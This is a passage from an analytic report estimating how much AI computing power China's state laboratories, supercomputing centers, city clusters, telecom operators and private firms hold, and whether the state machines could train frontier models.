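| Tianhe-3 | Tianjin center, Guangzhou center or both | running | 3,600 to 7,200 | 1,800 to 7,200 |
| Dengfeng (Zhengzhou) | unclear | running | 17,000 to 49,000 | 17,000 to 49,000 |
| Sugon's second 100,000-card system | unclear | planned | unknown | unknown |

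Without planned capacity, the three largest machines are Dengfeng, LineShine and the running part of Cloud Brain III. At 16 bits they come to

5,050 + 11,100 + 17,000 ≈ 33,000 H100-equivalents at the low end,

10,100 + 11,100 + 49,000 ≈ 70,000 at the high end.

At 8 bits the range is 42,000 to 81,000. Completing Cloud Brain III would add at most 6,100. The uncertainty about Dengfeng's chips matters much more, because the low and high estimates for Dengfeng differ by more than everything the laboratories own.

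Adding the older machines and Zhejiang Lab's cluster but leaving out Dengfeng gives a total of 29,000 to 44,000 at 16 bits, or 34,000 to 54,000 at 8 bits. The Zhejiang Lab figure is the weakest part, since it assumes the lab bought one of two Huawei chip models.

Some of the omitted machines would add little to the total. Cloud Brain I would add the equivalent of about 121 H100s, and Zhejiang Lab's satellites two or three. TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A have no published FP16 speeds, but even at four times their FP64 speeds they would add fewer than 1,000. Other gaps could be larger. Shanghai AI Laboratory's own holdings are unknown, and the centers in Jinan, Changsha, Kunshan and Chengdu are left out because they have no usable figure for AI computing power.

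### How much computing power China has

In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese users had access to AI chips equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate is the sum of four sources of supply.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nvidia and AMD sales |
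| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | simulation using court cases and press reports |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | company reports and Epoch AI's data |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | simulation using known data centers and tender documents |

About 1.8 million of these are in China and the other million abroad. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C make up more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total.

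The smuggling and rental figures are educated guesses. For each, ChinaTalk's analyst gave every unknown a range of plausible values, had a computer draw from those ranges many times, and took the median result. The estimates are sensitive to new evidence. The median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting 2.5 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. The count includes chips that have since burned out.

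A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much computing power China would need to train its models and serve their users. It also arrived at about 2.8 million, and the two analysts compared results only after finishing. The match is encouraging but weak evidence. The second analyst called this demand-based method less precise and acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

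Epoch AI's figures look much lower because they cover less. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In the same dataset, Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world total, so Chinese companies would own a little over 1 million. This leaves out chips that were smuggled, rented abroad, or designed by smaller Chinese firms such as Hygon and Cambricon.

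Epoch AI estimated smuggling separately, in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so evidence about missing chips and evidence about China's gray market should lead to similar totals. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents based on missing chips and 700,000 based on the gray market. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter has been detected, but it allows for 10 to 80 percent.

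The 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, which implies a total of 1.9 to 2 million. That is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside the country. The two totals are only partly independent, because ChinaTalk took its Huawei and Nvidia figures from Epoch AI.

The Chinese government's own total is higher and more recent. An official of the industry ministry put the country's AI computing power at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, as 周 and 赵 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, reported. The announcement didn't specify a number format, but Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, labels an earlier figure in the same series, 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, as FP16. The conversion is then

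2,592,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.989 PFLOPS per H100 ≈ 2.6 million H100-equivalents.

Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the ministry's figure for the end of March as 1,882 EFLOPS, which converts to 1.9 million. The official count roughly matches the two foreign estimates of what was in the country in early 2026.

The official total doubled from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 to 1,590 at the end of that year, as reported by Global Times. The increase equals more than 800,000 H100s in six months, nearly as many as ChinaTalk's estimate for all the Chinese-made chips sold up to April 2026. Officials had probably started counting more data centers as well as new chips. Another official body, the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2,400 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). It probably counts differently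 from the ministry, because otherwise growth would have slowed sharply over the summer.

The choice of total changes the state machines' share by nearly a factor of two.

| Estimate of AI chips in China | H100-equivalents | Three largest machines | Laboratories and centers, without Dengfeng |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.8 million | 2.3 to 4.5% | 1.9 to 3.0% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | 1.9 to 2.0 million | 2.1 to 4.3% | 1.7 to 2.9% |
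| Industry ministry, September 2026 | 2.6 million | 1.3 to 2.7% | 1.1 to 1.7% |

The ministry's total gives the fairest comparison because it is closest in date to the machines. Dengfeng and Cloud Brain III reached their present size only in the second half of 2026, so dividing them by a total from the start of the year overstates the state's share. LineShine also accounts for part of the difference between the rows because it counts for almost twice as much at 8 bits.

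Even if legal imports, smuggling and domestic production were all at the bottom of ChinaTalk's ranges, the three largest machines would make up at most about 7 percent of the chips in China.

### Private owners

The best-documented private site is Huawei's data center campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its Ascend 910B and 910C chips have the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. That roughly equals the high estimate for Dengfeng, LineShine and the running part of Cloud Brain III combined. The campus has cost an estimated $6.4 billion so far. Its computing equipment can draw 170 megawatts, four times what LineShine used in its TOP500 test.

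Huawei hasn't published a chip count for the site. Epoch AI's analysts look at satellite images for signs that a building is operating, such as moving fans on its cooling towers, and combine them with the buildings' reported capacity and the share of racks in use. They can date a building's opening fairly well this way, but the number of chips inside is less certain.

| Date | Status | H100-equivalents at Horinger |
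|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | running | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | running | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | running | 81,000 |
| Late December 2026 | projected | 104,000 |
| Early 2028 | projected | 141,000 |

The building that opened at Huawei's Horinger site in August 2026 added about 40,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much computing power as all the state laboratories and supercomputing centers have combined, excluding Dengfeng. Huawei is also building a similar campus in Wuhu, in eastern China.

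The size of the fleets owned by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent is much harder to establish. Epoch AI's ownership database does not yet break down holdings by Chinese company. Its article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names the three companies among the buyers of about a million Nvidia GPUs legally delivered to China in 2024, but each company's share is unclear. If all of those GPUs were H20s, a model that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules, they would equal about 150,000 H100s.

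Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts all official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 at about 400,000 H100-equivalents. If one of the three companies had bought a seventh of that, it would own more computing power than all the laboratories and centers combined, excluding Dengfeng, even at the high estimate for the state holdings. A seventh is a modest share for companies that are among the country's largest buyers, and it leaves out any Chinese or smuggled chips they own. Each of the three therefore probably has a larger AI fleet than the laboratories and centers combined, though this is inferred rather than based on a count of their chips.

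A company's chip sales don't show how many chips it keeps for itself. ChinaTalk estimates that T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer, has sold 470,000 accelerators, equal to 70,500 H100s. Alibaba's own cloud may use many of them, but others have gone to outside customers. The same is true of Baidu's chip business, Kunlunxin, which has sold an estimated 200,000 chips, equal to 25,800 H100s.

Chinese cloud companies may also own more chips than they rent to customers. Omdia's *China Hyperscalers Commercialize AI Amid Export Restrictions but Modern GPUs Remain Limited* describes heavy stockpiling of H800s and H20s in 2024 and early 2025, but says the chips are hard to find in Chinese clouds. The companies may be keeping them for their own models and apps, in which case a survey of what their clouds rent out would miss much of what they own.

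Private companies can use more computing power than they own because they also rent chips. ByteDance uses a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, through the American company Oracle, and this cluster is the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's figure for computing power abroad. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI credits chips to their owner, so it does not count Oracle's chips as part of ByteDance's fleet.

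Smuggled chips are another hidden part of private holdings. Epoch AI lists their buyers as a separate group because it doesn't know how much they overlap with the official customers. One broker described a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, so the buyers are not all well-known AI companies. Some of the chips could also have reached state institutions.

All the Chinese sites are small by American standards. The largest AI data center in the world, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is 18 times as many as Horinger holds and more than half of the industry ministry's total for all of China.

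### City clusters and telecom operators

Much publicly owned computing power belongs to neither laboratories nor supercomputing centers. A prominent example is Shenzhen's 14,000P cluster, which uses roughly 14,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to DIGITIMES Asia. At the chip's published FP16 speeds, those chips would provide 10,500 to 11,200 PFLOPS. The cluster therefore equals between 10,600 and 14,200 H100s, depending on whether the chip count or the headline 14,000 PFLOPS is more accurate. Either way, it is at least as large as the running part of Cloud Brain III in the same city.

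Nearly 50 companies, universities and research institutes have signed up for the cluster's second phase. DIGITIMES Asia also reports 92 percent utilization, which almost certainly means the share of capacity customers have taken, not the share of peak speed. The cluster is part of a city project, but neither DIGITIMES Asia nor Global Times names the owner.

Beijing's AI Public Computing Platform is similar in size. Construction began in September 2023, and the platform had 3,500P by March 2024 and more than 10,000P a year later, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. The later figure equals about 10,100 H100s if it measures FP16 performance and half as many if it measures 8-bit performance. The platform may well have grown since.

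In July 2026, Shaoguan, a city in northern Guangdong, opened a cluster of 11,520 Ascend cards in 30 supernodes, with a total of 9,000 PFLOPS. *大湾区首个昇腾万卡智算集群在广东韶关上线* (中国新闻网, 2026) describes it as the largest Chinese-made training cluster of any telecom operator in southern China. The figures are unusually consistent. They work out to 384 cards per supernode, the same as Huawei's CloudMatrix384, and 0.78 PFLOPS per card, which is within the 910C's published FP16 range. The cluster therefore equals about 9,100 H100s. Since the Shaoguan figures are evidently FP16, those for Cloud Brain III, another Ascend project in Guangdong, are a little more likely to be FP16 too.

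Shaoguan's Communist Party secretary said the city had 40,000P in operation, including five clusters of the ten-thousand-card class. That is four times the capacity Cloud Brain III has running. But Shaoguan's data centers host machines for many customers, so the 40,000P doesn't belong to the city government.

The telecom operators' fleets are much larger. China Mobile had 92.5 EFLOPS of AI computing power at FP16, according to its 2025 sustainability report. The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that the total had passed 107 EFLOPS by July 2026. That equals about 108,000 H100s if it is also measured at FP16. China Mobile alone therefore has more than twice as much as the laboratories and supercomputing centers, excluding Dengfeng. However, no single training run could use all of it, because it is spread across sites that include several clusters of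 more than 10,000 GPUs, 12 regional centers and 1,500 "edge" nodes (small sites close to users).

China Telecom reports 91 EFLOPS of "self-owned and accessed" computing power for 2025. The "accessed" part is other owners' machines that its platform can reach, like most of the GPUs on the National Supercomputing Internet. In mid-2025, when the combined figure was 77 EFLOPS, the company owned only 43. Its own fleet at the end of the year was probably between 43 and 91 EFLOPS, or 43,000 to 92,000 H100-equivalents. China Unicom, the third operator, has more than 20 EFLOPS at one site in Henan, but that figure is given without a number format and excludes its other sites.

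### What counts as the state

The central government controls the telecom operators, so it is reasonable to call them part of the state. But they have shareholders and sell computing power commercially, so a ministry can't easily reassign their machines to a national project. A comparison focused on publicly funded research should leave them out, but an estimate of how much computing power Beijing could direct in an emergency should include them, and could reasonably include private companies too.

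Each row of the following table adds to the one above it. The shares use the industry ministry's total of 2.6 million H100-equivalents.

| What counts as the state | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | Share of AI computing power in China |
|---|---|---|
| State laboratories | 8,700 to 19,000 | 0.3 to 0.7% |
| Plus national supercomputing centers | 29,000 to 44,000 | 1.1 to 1.7% |
| Plus Dengfeng | 46,000 to 93,000 | 1.8 to 3.5% |
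| Plus the Shenzhen and Beijing city clusters | 62,000 to 117,000 | 2.4 to 4.5% |
| Plus China Mobile and China Telecom | 214,000 to 317,000 | 8 to 12% |

The Shaoguan cluster has no separate row because an operator's total probably already includes it. The two city clusters could also overlap with the operators' figures, but removing both clusters would lower the last row by only about one percentage point.

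The last row is more likely too low than too high because it leaves out China Unicom and nearly all the city computing centers. Tao counts more than 30 cities developing such centers, with large technology firms and state-owned enterprises leading the work. Global Times reports that China had 42 clusters of the ten-thousand-card class at the end of 2025. Identifying each cluster's owner would improve the estimate of the state's share far more than a better figure for Cloud Brain III would.

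### Ownership since 2019

In Epoch AI's worldwide dataset, the private share of AI computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Epoch AI attributes the change to AI's growing economic importance, which led companies to build more and faster clusters. Private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold, so the ratio of private to public rose by about half every year.

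The dataset can't show whether the same happened in China. It covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and American systems dominate it. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* notes that Chinese systems appear without names and with rounded specifications, so outsiders can't easily check how it classifies them. It also counts any company-owned machine as private unless the government paid for a substantial part of it. By that rule, China Mobile's fleet would mostly count as private, and the state's share in China would be closer to the figure in the table's fourth row than to the one in its fifth.

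The trend appears similar among the Chinese machines. The capacity of Peng Cheng Laboratory's largest computer grew from 1,060 H100-equivalents in October 2020 to between 5,050 and 10,100 six years later, or by 30 to 46 percent a year. That is well below the 80 percent annual growth of public capacity worldwide, although one laboratory's best machine is not directly comparable with a whole sector. Among the supercomputing centers, LineShine has less than twice the 16-bit speed of OceanLight, which is five years older. The industry ministry's total for the whole country more than doubled in the year to September 2026.

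The exception is Dengfeng, which Sugon more than tripled in size within months. That pace is closer to Huawei's at Horinger than to that of any laboratory or supercomputing center.

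## Whether these machines were built for frontier model training

No state laboratory or national supercomputing center has announced a computer whose main purpose is to train a frontier model. Peng Cheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain III comes closest, because training large Chinese models is one of its official purposes. On paper, the part now in trial operation could do the main training run of a leading Chinese model in under three months, but it would need more than four years to match the largest known run in the world. Training PengCheng Mind, the largest documented language model from any of the state machines, took less than half a percent of the computation used in that largest run.

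### What the builders had in mind

A cluster built for training usually has a particular developer lined up to use it. 证券时报's *上海万卡级智算中心试运行 服务对象直指大模型企业* (2026) describes a ten-thousand-card cluster in Shanghai's Pudong district that was entering trial operation in November 2026. Most of its chips are Chinese. During construction, its planners settled which model developer it would serve. That developer is rumored to be Z.ai, which declined to comment. None of the state laboratories or centers has announced such a client.

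| Machine | Stated purpose | Main chip | How people use it | Largest documented language model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | Chinese AI hardware at scale, shared research | Ascend 910 | 70 percent of time open to outsiders, occasional very large jobs | PengCheng Mind, 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Cloud Brain III | large-model training and AI for Science | probably Ascend 910C | users not announced | none |
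| Zhejiang Lab's clusters | AI for Science | not published | the lab's own scientists, through a shared scheduler | none with a known size |
| Sunway and Tianhe machines | simulation | many-core processors | scientists, with some jobs on nearly the whole machine | short tests |
| LineShine | simulation combined with AI | LX2 | universities and manufacturers | none |
| Dengfeng (Zhengzhou) | simulation and AI as a public service | Hygon and others | open to anyone, mostly small jobs | runs on about 10,000 cards for unnamed companies |

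The chips in a machine are better evidence of its purpose than a press release, because builders pay for the chips. Peng Cheng Laboratory bought accelerators that are good at 16-bit arithmetic and poor at 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), even though 睿思网 lists AI for science alongside large-model training among Cloud Brain III's purposes. The designers of LineShine and the Sunway machines devoted much of their chips to FP64, which a language model doesn't need. When LineShine topped the TOP500 in June, its chief designer, Lu Yutong, listed its uses as scientific computing, AI inference and large-scale simulation, according to 广东省高性能计算学会. Dengfeng's cards also handle FP64. Li Bin of Sugon told 杨 that not every purpose calls for a cluster of 100,000 cards and that builders should start from what applications need.

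How an operator divides machine time matters as much as the chips. A frontier training run is a single job that occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Scientists at the supercomputing centers take over whole machines, but for much shorter periods. The best-documented training run on LineShine lasted about two and a half hours, and the average job at Dengfeng uses 16 card-hours. The only clear record of a longer run comes from Peng Cheng, where training PengCheng Mind occupied 84 percent of Cloud Brain II for at least 24 days.

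### What each machine could compute in 90 days

The most computation a machine can contribute to a training run is

peak speed × utilization × time.

Ninety days is about 7.78 million seconds. At 35 percent utilization, Cloud Brain III could do

10,000 PFLOPS × 0.35 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations with the part now running,

16,000 PFLOPS × 0.35 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations once it is complete.

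Both results would halve if the laboratory's figures are 8-bit speeds. The 35 percent is also somewhat generous. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei's engineers reached 30.0 percent on about 6,000 Ascend chips with a sparse model of 718 billion parameters, after a long effort to improve on a baseline of 18.9 percent on 4,000 chips. At 30 percent, the running part of Cloud Brain III would perform 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and at 18.9 percent it would perform 1.5 × 10²⁵.

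The other machines need different assumptions. For LineShine, the table uses 20 percent utilization, which is close to the average Zhou and colleagues achieved with their atomic models. Dengfeng has no published utilization figure, so the table uses Huawei's 30 percent. For OceanLight, the table uses the speed that the BaGuaLu team sustained.

| Machine | 16-bit peak (PFLOPS) | Utilization | Operations in 90 days |
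|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | 1,049 | 30% | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Cloud Brain III, in trial operation | 10,000 | 35% | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Cloud Brain III, planned total | 16,000 | 35% | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| OceanLight | about 5,950 | about 17% (measured speed) | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| LineShine | 10,940 | 20% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Dengfeng, one unit of 10,240 cards | 1,700 to 5,000 | 30% | 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Dengfeng, all 100,000 cards | 16,800 to 48,800 | 30% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

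The last row for Dengfeng is hypothetical, since the unnamed companies that have pretrained models there used only about one unit. Li told Yang that going from 10,000 cards to 100,000 is not as simple as multiplying by ten.

### How that compares with real training runs

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V4, released in April 2026, probably took more.

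In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates how much computation it took to train two newer Chinese models. LongCat 2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of 48 billion per token. Training it on more than 35 trillion tokens took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it trained the model on, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, as for LongCat, and estimates 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ for those inputs, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the number of tokens.

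The largest known training run is much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest run of mid-2026 would have taken around 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, but this is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any particular model.

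| Model | Estimated operations | Time on the running part of Cloud Brain III at 35% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 11 days |
| LongCat 2.0 (2026) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 33 days |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | about 5 weeks |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.2 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 10 to 11 weeks |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 years |

Whether Cloud Brain III could train a frontier model depends largely on which models count as frontier. It is about the right size for the best Chinese models of 2026, but it and every other state machine are far too small for a training run like Grok 4's. Even all of Dengfeng, on the highest estimate of its speed, would need 13 months for such a run.

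Training computation is an imperfect guide to a model's quality. Western commentators have called Kimi K3 a frontier-class model, although it was probably trained with about a twentieth of the computation used for Grok 4. A developer with good ideas about model design could train a better model on Cloud Brain III than one would expect from the table.

The table also covers only the final run. Developers first have to test designs and datasets on smaller models, and afterwards they train the finished model further for particular tasks. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a program's total computation. By that estimate, a laboratory that wanted its own Kimi K3 would need at least 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, or about a year of Cloud Brain III's entire present capacity even if nothing went wrong. If Peng Cheng kept only 30 percent of the machine for itself, as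 it does with Cloud Brain II, its share over 90 days would be about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for DeepSeek-V3 but not for LongCat 2.0.

### What the peak speeds leave out

**Failures.** A training run usually stops when any one of its chips or links fails, so bigger machines stop more often. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Suppose each GPU's network link lasts five years on average, which is 43,800 hours. The first failure then comes after about

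43,800 hours ÷ 100,000 links ≈ 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes.

With the same links, a machine with 12,500 accelerators, roughly the number inferred for Cloud Brain III, would stop every three and a half hours. Real links may fail less often, but chips, memory and software fail too.

Training time also depends on how quickly an interrupted job restarts. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators of a new type. In March 2025, when operators dealt with failures by hand, an interrupted job took an average of 2.52 hours to resume. By July, software handled most of the recovery and the average was under 10 minutes. On a machine that runs for three and a half hours between failures, that improvement would raise the share of time spent training from 58 percent to about 95 percent, before counting the work lost since the last saved copy.

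Published results for large runs vary widely. Meituan trained LongCat-Flash on tens of thousands of accelerators within 30 days and reports 98.48 percent availability (*LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, 2025). The team also used idle moments to check for silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning. For the later LongCat 2.0, which ran on Chinese chips, Cunningham assumes that only 40 to 75 percent of the elapsed time went into useful training.

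With 30 percent utilization and Cunningham's allowance for lost time, Cloud Brain III would need about four to seven months for a run the size of Kimi K3's, instead of ten or eleven weeks. Cunningham estimates that finishing such a run in 90 days would take about 27,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, which he rates as similar to the 910C for training. Cloud Brain III has perhaps half that many chips.

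**Links between chips.** Engineers often divide a large model into stages, each on its own group of chips, and pass small batches of data from one stage to the next. The later stages have nothing to do at the start of each step, and the earlier ones have to wait at the end. With *p* stages and *m* batches, the idle share is

(*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1),

or 27 percent for four stages and eight batches. China Telecom's engineers found a way around this on their Ascend 910Cs. As they explain in *TeleChat to Xing4*, they spread the parameters over the chips of each supernode and fetched every layer just before using it. This removed the stages and cut the time per training step by 12.6 percent. It works because the links inside a supernode are very fast. Cloud Brain III also has supernodes, so it could probably use the same method if its links are fast enough.

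Chinese accelerators need a lot of software checking and tuning that Nvidia's users can mostly skip. Before China Telecom and Huawei trained one of their TeleChat3 models on thousands of devices, they ran the same model on two kinds of hardware and found that the results diverged. The first prediction matched, so the fault had to be in how the software adjusted the parameters afterwards. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to weight decay, a routine that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step and that one of the frameworks applied differently. Such an error can make a very expensive model worse without causing a crash.

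Some problems hardly show up until a job is very large. On China Telecom's cluster, background programs on the ordinary processors sometimes delayed the instructions going to the accelerators. Moving these programs out of the way made training 1 to 2 percent faster on 512 accelerators, but 5 to 10 percent faster on 8,192. With more chips, at least one is more likely to be late, and the rest have to wait for it. An operator that mostly runs small jobs has little chance to find such problems.

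Tuning can make training much faster. Three changes to the training software, including removing the stages, cut China Telecom's time per step from 36.4 seconds to 24.5 on 1,024 accelerators. Huawei's engineers went further and designed the model around the chip, comparing about 10,000 configurations in a simulator before choosing one. In the simulation, a version with 61 layers trained nearly 15 percent faster than an otherwise identical one with 66. A developer who moved a model from Nvidia chips to Cloud Brain III without such tuning should therefore expect lower utilization than published.

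Training a frontier model on these machines takes engineers who know both the model and the chip, and there aren't many of them. The TeleChat3 report lists 54 authors, 17 of whom work for Huawei. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that Huawei was also sending teams to Baidu, Tencent and iFLYTEK to help them move their training software to Ascend. Peng Cheng Laboratory has an advantage over the supercomputing centers because it has worked with Huawei since 2019 and has trained a 201-billion-parameter model. But it trained that model in 2023, on a quarter as many chips as Cloud Brain III probably has.

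Even so, the hardware is clearly good enough to train large models. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips, according to *Pangu Ultra* (2025). If those chips were 910Bs, Cloud Brain III already has about three times their combined peak speed.

### Where Chinese companies train

China's leading developers still do most of their biggest training runs on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI found that over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. It dates the first model trained entirely on Chinese hardware to January 2024, when iFLYTEK released Spark 3.5. That date is wrong if research models count, because PanGu-α was trained on Cloud Brain II almost three years earlier.

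The pattern had not changed much by July 2026, but many of the chips were now abroad. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations at the AI conference in Shanghai. In it, Graylin writes that frontier training "still relies largely on international Blackwell-class hardware accessed through offshore partners". Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after the H100. People in the industry told him that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind. He doesn't name the countries, but ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia and Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia fit the description.

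DeepSeek optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that it used them for some of the training. That training could have been the initial pretraining or only the later stages, which are much easier to split among separate groups of chips. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newest. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 chips could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of the later training, but that there is no evidence V4 was pretrained on Huawei hardware. He thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

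Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without ever returning to an earlier saved version of the model. It also says each accelerator had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which rules out Huawei's 910C and suggests the older 910B or a similar chip. Fifty thousand 910Bs would have about as much computing power as 19,000 H100s, nearly twice that of the part of Cloud Brain III that is running. LongCat 2.0 scores near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on benchmarks, making it capable but not a leading model.

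China Telecom has trained a TeleChat3 model with more than a trillion parameters on 8,192 Ascend devices and is now training trillion-parameter models in its newer Xing 4 series. Huawei trains its Pangu models on its own chips. As far as the published accounts show, these companies used commercial clusters, and none of the companies credits a state laboratory or national supercomputing center with the computing power. Dengfeng, where Li's unnamed companies did their pretraining, comes closest to being an exception, but nobody has shown that the state owns it.

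### Research facilities, or proving grounds and a reserve

One interpretation is that the state machines are research facilities that matter little to frontier AI. Without Dengfeng, they hold between 1 and 2 percent of China's AI computing power. Most of them have chips designed largely for simulation, and outside researchers use much of their computing time. The best Chinese developers rent or buy their own chips and don't appear to be waiting for Cloud Brain III. On this view, asking whether LineShine could train a rival to Grok misunderstands what the machine is for.

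Government policy gives this reading some support. In 2025, China's industry ministry invited companies and public institutions to develop 22 technologies for better data centers, chiefly for AI training and inference (*Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology*, 2025, English translation by CSET). The program aims to improve equipment across the industry and doesn't assign frontier training to the state's own laboratories.

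The other reading is that the machines matter for reasons a comparison of training runs does not capture. They give Chinese chipmakers a first large customer that can tolerate immature software, and they give Beijing computers it can direct without negotiating with shareholders.

The first half of that argument is strong for Cloud Brain II. 熊 reported that it won its state prize partly for the commercial Ascend clusters that followed, though export controls may explain much of the growth in those clusters. It also fits LineShine, the first large machine to use the LX2 and its new type of fast memory.

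Cloud Brain III fits less well as a proving ground for new Chinese chips. Huawei was already shipping the 910C in large numbers in 2025, and Meituan had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators before the laboratory's trial began. By 2026 companies were proving the chips themselves, at a larger scale and with customers to satisfy. Peng Cheng could still regain that role if it builds the remaining 6,000 PFLOPS with a newer chip that companies haven't yet tried.

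The laboratories' and centers' machines are too small to be much of a reserve. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad. If Washington cut off that access, all the laboratories and centers together, excluding Dengfeng, could replace only 3 to 4 percent of it. They also couldn't pool their machines for one large run, because Ascend chips, LX2s and Sunway processors use different software and networks. Huawei's Horinger campus, which has about 81,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, would be far more useful to requisition.

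A small reserve could still be valuable if a single project had priority over everything else. Cloud Brain III could complete a training run the size of LongCat 2.0's in roughly two to three months, even allowing for failures. Taking a free model from a private company and training it further for the government's purposes, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did with Atria Dawn, would take much less time. That might appeal to an agency that didn't want its data on a commercial cloud, although there is no public evidence that Beijing has such plans.

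Cloud Brain III's first year of operation should help to separate the two readings. If the laboratory publishes a list of users and most are university groups running small jobs, it is a research facility with an unusually powerful computer. A months-long reservation for one developer, or a finished model trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations, would suggest frontier training. Utilization and failure rates from a long run would also help, particularly if Huawei or its customers then adopted the fixes. An order from Beijing or the province moving scientists off a machine to make room for a national AI project would suggest that the machines serve as a reserve.
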